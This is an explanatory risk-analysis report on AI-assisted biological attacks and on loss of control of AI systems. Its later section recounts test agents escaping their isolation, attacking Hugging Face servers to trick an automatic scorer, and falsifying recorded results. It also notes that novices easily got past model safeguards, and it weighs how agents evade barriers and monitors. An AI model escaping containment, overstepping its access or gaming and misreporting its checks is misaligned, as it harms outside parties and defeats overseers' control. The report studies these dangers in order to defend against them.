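A biological attack uses a microbe or toxin to make people ill, sometimes fatally. If the disease is contagious, it can reach people the attacker never came near. The hazard is a harmful agent together with someone willing and able to make and release it. Exposure is the number of people who share air or close contact with the agent or with anyone it has infected. Vulnerability is how easily those people become infected and how badly they fare, which depends on their immunity, general health and the medical care they can get.

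*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the AI model's capability as the hazard and the release of the biological agent as the event that leads to harm. But an attacker also needs a motive, practical skill and materials.

Contagion also makes the factors harder to separate. Each infected person becomes a new source of infection, so a vaccine that keeps a nurse from catching the disease also keeps her from exposing her patients.

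### Why biological attacks are rare

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Manheim, who founded a group that studies such risks, explains that most people don't want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources for it. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will supply the missing expertise.

A rough calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose that, among a billion adults, one in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 100, the expected number would rise to ten, even though no more people wanted to cause mass death. These people would still need money, equipment and materials, and have to avoid attracting attention.

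They would also have to get many steps right in a row. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a project with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, and concludes that the odds stay very low even if AI helps with some of the steps. That is true if AI helps with only a few. But if AI raised the chance of success at every step to 70 per cent, the whole project would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, about ten times as often.

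### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each person four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

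For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. At growing cells, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

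With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. There were also signs of some benefit. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed 21 of them.

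If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models might not change much. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests they needed to see how to do things. But SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models are likely to make fewer mistakes, so this obstacle may not last.

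The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore can't show how likely a real attack is. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

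### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models, so most of the later evidence comes from written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored 22 per cent on average, novices with AI models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent.

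The novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. This gap between the answers models can give and the use beginners make of them also appeared in the laboratory, where people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. People in the AI group had access to o3 but did no better on the core tasks than people without AI, so a model's high test scores are poor evidence that its users will succeed in a laboratory.

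Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make known biological or chemical weapons. Its assessment of the newer models focuses on whether they could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

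Companies make these assessments of their own products. Anthropic seems to have introduced no new automated test of the expert question between May 2026 and the release of Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The evidence supports treating AI's contribution to the hazard as real and growing, but nobody can yet quantify it reliably.

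### Agents that don't spread between people

An attack with a non-contagious agent is a little like a flood. It harms the people it reaches but doesn't spread from them to others, so the risk formula works reasonably well.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them soon after exposure. Health officials offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed, and none of those who took them is known to have fallen ill. Some of these people would have stayed well without treatment, so we can't tell how many cases the antibiotics prevented.

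Stockpiles of antibiotics and antidotes reduce vulnerability to such an attack if doctors recognise it in time and the drugs work against that agent. Air filters in a station or government building reduce exposure. But an attacker can choose a building without filters, so medicines that can reach any city are a more dependable defence.

### When an outbreak grows or shrinks

With a contagious agent, the important figure is how many other people each case infects. If each case infects three others on average, 100 cases lead to 300, then 900, but if each infects fewer than one, the outbreak dies out.

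Take a disease in which each case infects three others, and two measures that each cut transmission by 40 per cent:

3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08

The outbreak still grows, although slowly. A third measure that cuts transmission by a further 10 per cent makes it shrink:

1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972

The table shows how many people would eventually catch the disease in a country of 10 million, starting from 100 cases. It assumes that nobody is immune at first, that recovered people can't catch the disease again, that everyone mixes evenly and that the measures stay in place throughout.

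| Infected by each case at first | Measures | Infected by each case with measures | Total infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 3 | 9.4 million |
| 3 | Two cuts of 40% | 1.08 | 1.4 million |
| 3 | Two cuts of 40% and one of 10% | 0.97 | about 3,600 |
| 6 | None | 6 | almost 10 million |
| 6 | Two cuts of 40% and one of 10% | 1.94 | 7.8 million |

The third measure prevents almost 1.4 million infections because it brings the reproduction number below one, though a planner who looked only at its 10 per cent cut would think it hardly worth buying. Against the more contagious disease, the same three measures together prevent only about a fifth of all infections. The simple formula, in which a 10 per cent cut prevents 10 per cent of the loss, would be badly wrong in both cases.

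Defenders also don't know in advance which of these diseases they will face. To stop one in which each case initially infects six other people, they must cut transmission by more than 83 per cent. That would take four measures that each cut the remaining transmission by 40 per cent.

Measures that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it down. If each round of infection takes five days, a disease that each infected person initially passes to six others on average goes from 100 new cases a round to a million in about 26 days without measures and 69 days with them. The extra six weeks help hospitals prepare but are too short to develop a vaccine. If each person instead infects 1.08 others on average, new cases take about 45 days to double. If a vaccine arrived after 11 months, fewer than 200,000 people would have caught the disease by then.

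### Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light inactivates airborne microbes. All three reduce exposure because fewer people breathe in enough of the agent to become infected. Unlike most medical defences, they work against many airborne agents without anyone having to identify the agent first, so an attacker gains little by switching from one airborne virus to another.

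Buonanno and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools*, compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy. The risk of infection was at least 74 per cent lower in classrooms with mechanical ventilation than in those that relied on windows. But only 316 classrooms had such systems, and their schools may have differed in other ways.

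Gettings and colleagues (2021) found that COVID-19 cases in primary schools in the US state of Georgia were 39 per cent lower in schools that had improved their ventilation, and 48 per cent lower in those that also filtered or disinfected the air. The study was not randomised. A randomised trial of bedroom air filters in Australian care homes found no statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections, perhaps because residents also met elsewhere.

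Disinfecting the air in a building doesn't prevent infections that happen elsewhere. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught the disease in Philadelphia schools with ultraviolet lamps in their classrooms, compared with 54 per cent in schools without them. But later trials found much less benefit in places where pupils also met on crowded school buses. If half of all infections happen in public buildings, a system that prevents 80 per cent of those infections reduces the total by only 40 per cent.

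Older ultraviolet lamps have to shine above people's heads because their light can harm skin and eyes. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength that hardly penetrates living tissue, so lamps can shine into an occupied room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five such lamps in a room-sized chamber with three changes of air an hour. The lamps cut the concentration of airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour.

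That is a measurement of bacteria in air, and there is much less evidence on how many infections such lamps prevent in real buildings. They can't clean the air in the few centimetres between two people talking. They would also have to be installed in most places where people meet, which would take years. Unlike masks, though, they would keep working when people grew tired of precautions.

### Masks and respirators

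A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles if it fits properly. It reduces the wearer's exposure, but the benefit to a whole population is smaller because many people go without one or take it off to eat or sleep.

Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran the largest trial of masks in everyday life, reported in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*. They handed out free masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh and encouraged people to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent, or 11 per cent where villagers received surgical masks. Universal use would probably have achieved more, since more than half the villagers still wore no mask. Respirators also filter better than the ordinary masks used in the trial.

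Eleven per cent is close to the final 10 per cent cut in the outbreak example, so a measure this modest can be decisive if the others have nearly stopped the outbreak. But a government has to buy respirators before it needs them. When COVID-19 arrived, the American national stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. If there aren't enough, nurses, power engineers and food suppliers should get them first, because everyone else depends on their work.

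### Vaccines and medical care

Vaccines reduce vulnerability by preparing the immune system, and many also reduce other people's exposure by preventing vaccinated people from passing on the disease. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccine prevented 95 per cent of symptomatic cases in its main trial, although protection against infection later weakened as immunity faded and the virus changed. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in that year. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but even the lower figure is far greater than the number of deaths that ventilation or masks have been shown to prevent.

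The main weakness of vaccines is that they usually work against only one disease. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which makes smallpox a less attractive weapon, but an attacker can choose an agent for which no vaccine exists. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Without other measures, a disease in which each case infects three others would have infected most of the population by then.

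Vaccines and air protection are therefore both needed. Cleaner air and respirators can slow the spread of an unknown disease while scientists develop a vaccine, which can then protect people in the homes and crowded places where air systems fail. AI may help scientists develop that vaccine faster. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up the development of vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

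Medical care also matters, and the hospital beds and stockpiles that Gandhi and colleagues use are reasonable indicators. But care gets worse as cases rise. A hospital with 20 intensive care beds can treat 15 severely ill patients well, but not 100. Reducing exposure therefore lowers both the number of people infected and the death rate among them.

### Screening orders for DNA

Model safeguards and the screening of DNA orders are meant to reduce the hazard. Biologists routinely order custom synthetic DNA from companies that make it. Companies that screen compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening doesn't depend on which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one.

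On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded life-science researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties. Suppliers must use screening software tested by a government institute, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run any job the software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

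The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Many suppliers already screen all customers voluntarily, but Gammack, who heads one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip the checks may win the order. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for all suppliers, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Two bills before Congress would do this.

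American law would still not cover DNA suppliers in other countries. About 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep their access to the American market. That seems plausible for large exporters but not for a small supplier with only local customers.

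In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening orders, and 90 per cent of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. If he knew which suppliers didn't screen, he could order from one of them and never fail. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep that information from becoming public, so that an attacker has to guess and risks being reported to the police with each attempt.

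Even compulsory screening has limits. Most systems check for similarity to known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can design sequences that resemble them less. Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, notes that the American policy does not cover older DNA printers already in use and that attackers have other ways to obtain dangerous agents. She calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

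### Safeguards on AI models

A model can refuse to help with dangerous biology, and its developer can restrict who gets the full version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

These restrictions can stop an attacker at the planning stage, before he orders anything, but they are easier to get around than a missing ingredient. In the study where novices scored 28 per cent, about nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study used earlier models, and more recent ones may have stronger safeguards. Restrictions on a closed model also don't affect someone who uses an open-weight model a few months later.

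Safeguards and screening work better together, because an attacker has to get past both. If each independently stopped 70 per cent of would-be attackers, 9 per cent would get through. In practice, a skilled attacker is more likely than a novice to get past either, so the two are not independent. Safeguards and screening probably do more to stop novices whom AI might newly enable than experts who were already dangerous.

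The outbreak example shows why even imperfect efforts to prevent attacks are worthwhile. Halving the number of attacks halves the expected number of infections, however contagious the disease. The three transmission measures prevent almost all infections if the disease starts with a reproduction number of three, but far fewer than half if it starts at six. A government that can't know which disease it will face has good reason to fund both attack prevention and transmission measures.

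### Mirror bacteria

Reducing vulnerability may not work at all against one possible agent, a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying to create mirror bacteria, whose key molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) argued that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant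 and animal species, including humans. Some of them, including Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells and stopped.

Filters would still catch mirror bacteria, because filtration depends on particle size, not molecular shape. Some existing antibiotics might also work, but vaccines might fail because they depend on the immune system recognizing the bacteria's mirror-image molecules. If the bacteria became established in soil and water, people would have to protect themselves indefinitely, and nobody could protect all crops and forests with filters or antibiotics.

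One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, since most of its potential food would have the wrong form. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no left or right form and that certain ordinary bacteria can live on them. A second objection is that a microbe whose molecules don't fit ours could not infect us. But some bacteria harm people with weak immune systems simply by growing inside them, and against a mirror bacterium everyone's immune system might be weak. Both replies rest on experiments with separate molecules and ordinary bacteria, so they show that the danger is possible but not how likely it is.

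Other scientists worry more about the effect on research. Zhu, a Chinese biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, responded in *Mirror of the unknown* (2025) that a mirror organism is still far off and that restrictions should not hold up useful work. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues also want that work to continue. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, though AI could shorten that time.

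The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where research should stop. The hazard is unusually easy to prevent at present, because the bacterium doesn't exist and few laboratories could try to make it. Prevention would also give up few of the expected benefits, since most come from molecules that can't reproduce. Prevention would become much harder once a laboratory had published a working method.

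## Loss of control of AI systems

Cyberattacks, fraud and biological attacks begin with a person who intends harm, but an AI system can also cause harm without an attacker, by acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The hazard is then the system's behavior. Exposure covers the people, computers and institutions the system can reach, and vulnerability is how much that behavior harms them. The harm is greater if, for example, nobody remembers how to do the work without the system.

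The formula handles small failures of this kind well. Suppose an office agent wrongly deletes a customer's files in one task out of 10,000, carries out 50,000 tasks a year, and half of the customers have no backup:

0.0001 deletions per task × 50,000 tasks × 0.5 = 2.5 permanent losses a year

A better model, fewer tasks or more backups would each lower the result.

Larger failures are harder to fit into the formula, and researchers don't agree on what counts as losing control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some definitions apply only to systems more intelligent than people, while others apply only when there is no clear way to regain control. They propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of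 control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

### Dividing by zero

Hendrycks and Mazeika's version of the disaster risk formula divides by the ability to cope, which may be zero after a loss of control. They conclude that the risk of an existential catastrophe is "limitlessly great" because such a catastrophe is permanent by definition.

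The risk score grows very large as the ability to cope approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. If the other three factors multiply to 8, the risk is 8 when the ability to cope is 1, 80 when it is 0.1, and 8,000 when it is 0.001.

An infinite risk score can't guide a decision. Halving the hazard would seem to achieve nothing, because the score would still be infinite. A system with a one in ten chance of escaping control would get the same score as one with a one in a million chance.

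The division causes this problem, and a different formula avoids it. Let *c* be the share of the harm that people can prevent or repair after they lose control:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability × (1 − *c*)

If *c* is zero, the last factor is 1 and the risk is finite. For example, if a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is eight million deaths a year, and halving the chance reduces the expected loss by four million. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which makes the loss much larger and perhaps impossible to estimate. But this added loss is the same whatever causes the extinction, so planners can still compare measures by how much they reduce the probability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do when they count "nines" of reliability.

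If *c* is zero, insurance, spare equipment and recovery plans achieve nothing because people can't recover, so any reduction in risk has to come from measures that take effect before control is lost. The claim that *c* would be zero is a conjecture about systems stronger than today's.

### Access that people grant

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction. In disaster researchers' terms, this state is more about exposure than vulnerability, combined with a capable system that has not yet misbehaved.

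People can create this state through a series of reasonable decisions. For example, a power company might use an AI agent to write maintenance reports from sensor readings. A manager then connects the agent to the switches at substations so it can carry out repairs that an engineer has approved. A year later, the company drops the approval step because the engineers have never rejected a proposal. The model is the same, but a misread sensor that would once have put a wrong sentence in a report can now cut off power to a city.

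The *Playbook* concentrates on three things that people can control without understanding the model's inner workings:

- **Deployment context** is what the system does and where. Organisations should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid, an army or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances** are the means of acting that are available to the system, such as the connection to the switches. Organisations should ask whether the task needs each one and what else the system could do with it.
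- **Permissions** are what the system may do with those means. It should have the fewest that its task requires.

Limiting affordances and permissions mainly lowers exposure. But Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to create pressure to grant more of both, since a company that lets its agents act without approval gets more work out of them. They expect society to reach the state of vulnerability unless it handles these pressures carefully. In that state, society would have to indefinitely prevent the trigger from causing a catastrophe, through testing, monitoring, technical controls, deployment rules and emergency plans. They call this "perennial suspension".

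They also argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because malfunctions would occur even if researchers solved alignment. They give no probabilities, and the argument depends on how the yearly chance changes. If it stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such event in a century is 63 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year as people learn, the cumulative chance never exceeds 2 per cent. Safeguards therefore have to keep improving at least as fast as the systems they restrain.

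### What OpenAI's agents reached

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

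Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to solve, and METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. The agents were mostly trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

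According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for other services. They got from the first server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

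The known harm was much smaller than this access would have allowed. The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets apparently connected to the test, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company was still assessing the damage. On the *Playbook*'s scale, the incident was probably a deviation, because the two companies contained it within weeks and it caused no known lasting harm.

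### What limited the damage

The harm was limited partly because the agents had a narrow goal. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A system trying to destroy data or stay hidden for months would have been far more dangerous with the same access.

Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly with its own AI tools, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

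OpenAI's response came too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day. It then stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, although it found another version still running on 29 July. The response probably prevented further harm, since the agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster on the day of the alert.

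OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, the security team found that agents had taken over an internal service, but the tests resumed two days later. People's ability to cope was therefore well above zero, but they used it slowly.

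### Which factor each remedy changed

OpenAI responded by changing its models, research systems and procedures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The table sorts the main remedies, treating the agents' conduct as the source of harm.

| Remedy | Factor |
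|---|---|
| Train models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Hazard |
| Shut down the main model and pause some training of others | Hazard |
| Monitor models' written reasoning and send alerts day and night | Hazard, if somebody stops the agents in time |
| Isolate tests more strictly and remove network connections | Exposure |
| Report software flaws to the developer that could fix them | Vulnerability |
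| Rebuild affected systems and plan who responds to the next incident | Coping capacity |

Most of these remedies reduce the hazard or exposure, and OpenAI had to carry them out. Hugging Face could fix its own software and monitor its network, as it would for any other cyberattack, but it had no say in whether the test took place.

OpenAI says that the agents would have been much less likely to attack outside systems under the instructions and software it uses for its public products. In tests after the incident, that tendency fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is encouraging but preliminary, and METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. A hundredfold fall in each agent's tendency to attack doesn't make an intrusion a hundred times less likely, because one agent that finds a way in can share it with hundreds of others.

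OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done, and the alert on 27 June had not stopped the test.

Future systems may also be harder to monitor. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. All the cases it saw were small and aimed at the automatic scorer, not at human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The agents showed little tendency to falsify their written reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning may remain useful for now.

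### Limits on access and adaptive attackers

Limiting an AI system's access works whatever makes the system misbehave, which is the best argument for doing it. An agent with no connection to a power grid can't switch the grid off, whether the agent has the wrong goals or a software bug. The operator can apply the limits today, without knowing the model's goals or predicting how it will fail.

Even incomplete limits can help. In one case during the intrusion, an agent obtained the credentials of a single server, but Hugging Face's permissions blocked its attempts to read more widely. Barriers also force a misbehaving system to do things that people may notice. The agents' efforts to get around OpenAI's controls caused the outage on 4 July and set off several alarms.

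A sufficiently capable AI system can behave like an adaptive attacker. OpenAI closed its agents' known routes to the internet on 5 and 6 July. Three early attempts to get out failed, but less than two days later the agents were online again by another route. OpenAI had tested the agents' isolation before the incident, but people can test only for the escape methods they think of.

Large numbers of agents make the problem worse. Suppose a system has three barriers, and each independently stops 90 per cent of attempts, so one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If 1,200 agents try once each, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then tell the others how. The barriers may also not be fully independent.

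A future system might also persuade somebody to give it more access. Stix and colleagues recommend planning for this possibility. One defence, similar to the call-back rule for payments, is to grant no new permission until a second person confirms the need through a channel the system can't use. This would stop a simple deception, but not a system that had persuaded both people.

Limits on access are very useful against malfunctions and against systems less capable than the people and tools guarding them, and they give operators time to notice a problem. But they can't be the main defence against a system that can find routes its guards have never considered, especially if *c* is zero and the first failure is permanent. The dependable options are then to make the system safe before running it, or not to build it. OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning when it delayed its largest training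 run to gather more evidence that its models were aligned.

### Handing over decisions gradually

People could lose control of AI systems by willingly letting them make decisions, even if the systems never break through any barrier. In Bernardi and colleagues' third example of adaptation, companies, governments and armies replace board members, policy-makers and commanders with AI systems that seem to decide faster or better. As the systems' work becomes too complicated for people to check, the institutions use other AI systems to audit it. Eventually, AI systems make important decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight, although nobody intended any harm.

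An AI system could make better decisions than human managers most of the time and still cause more damage. Suppose the managers make 100 bad decisions out of every 1,000, each costing £1 million, for a total of £100 million. Over the same 1,000 decisions, the AI system makes only 20 such mistakes, but it makes another that costs £200 million, for a total of £220 million. A trial of 100 decisions would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the £200 million mistake, and the system would then look like a clear improvement.

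Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at each stage. For avoidance, regulators could restrict automation in high-stakes roles until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. For defence, laws could require a person to oversee certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Institutions could also audit decisions before acting on them and protect whistleblowers. For remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from powerful positions, and organisations could share reports of failures.

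Restricting automation lowers exposure because fewer people are subject to the system's decisions. Human oversight can make bad decisions rarer, but only if the overseer has time to think. An official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of what the system recommends. Removing a harmful system requires people who can take over its work, so an agency whose experienced staff left ten years ago may have the legal power to remove the system but no practical way to replace it.

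In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two paths to catastrophe. On the "decisive" path, a very capable system takes over in a sudden, overt event. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Weakened institutions matter more on the accumulative path, because the final shock may be one that society could once have survived. Suppose a country can keep functioning if it loses up to 40 per cent of its essential services, and growing dependence on AI lowers that limit by a tenth each year. The country could at first survive a shock that disables 25 per cent of services, but after five years the limit would be below 24 per cent and the same shock would exceed it, even though the hazard had not grown. Preserving manual skills, backup systems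 and independent courts and newspapers could prevent the collapse, even if nobody could stop the shock.

Such measures do much less against a sudden takeover by a system that people can't outwit. But the two paths can overlap, because dependence on a system makes it harder to switch off. If stopping a suspect system would also cut off electricity and hospital records, officials will want to be sure before they act, and the system will keep running while they investigate.
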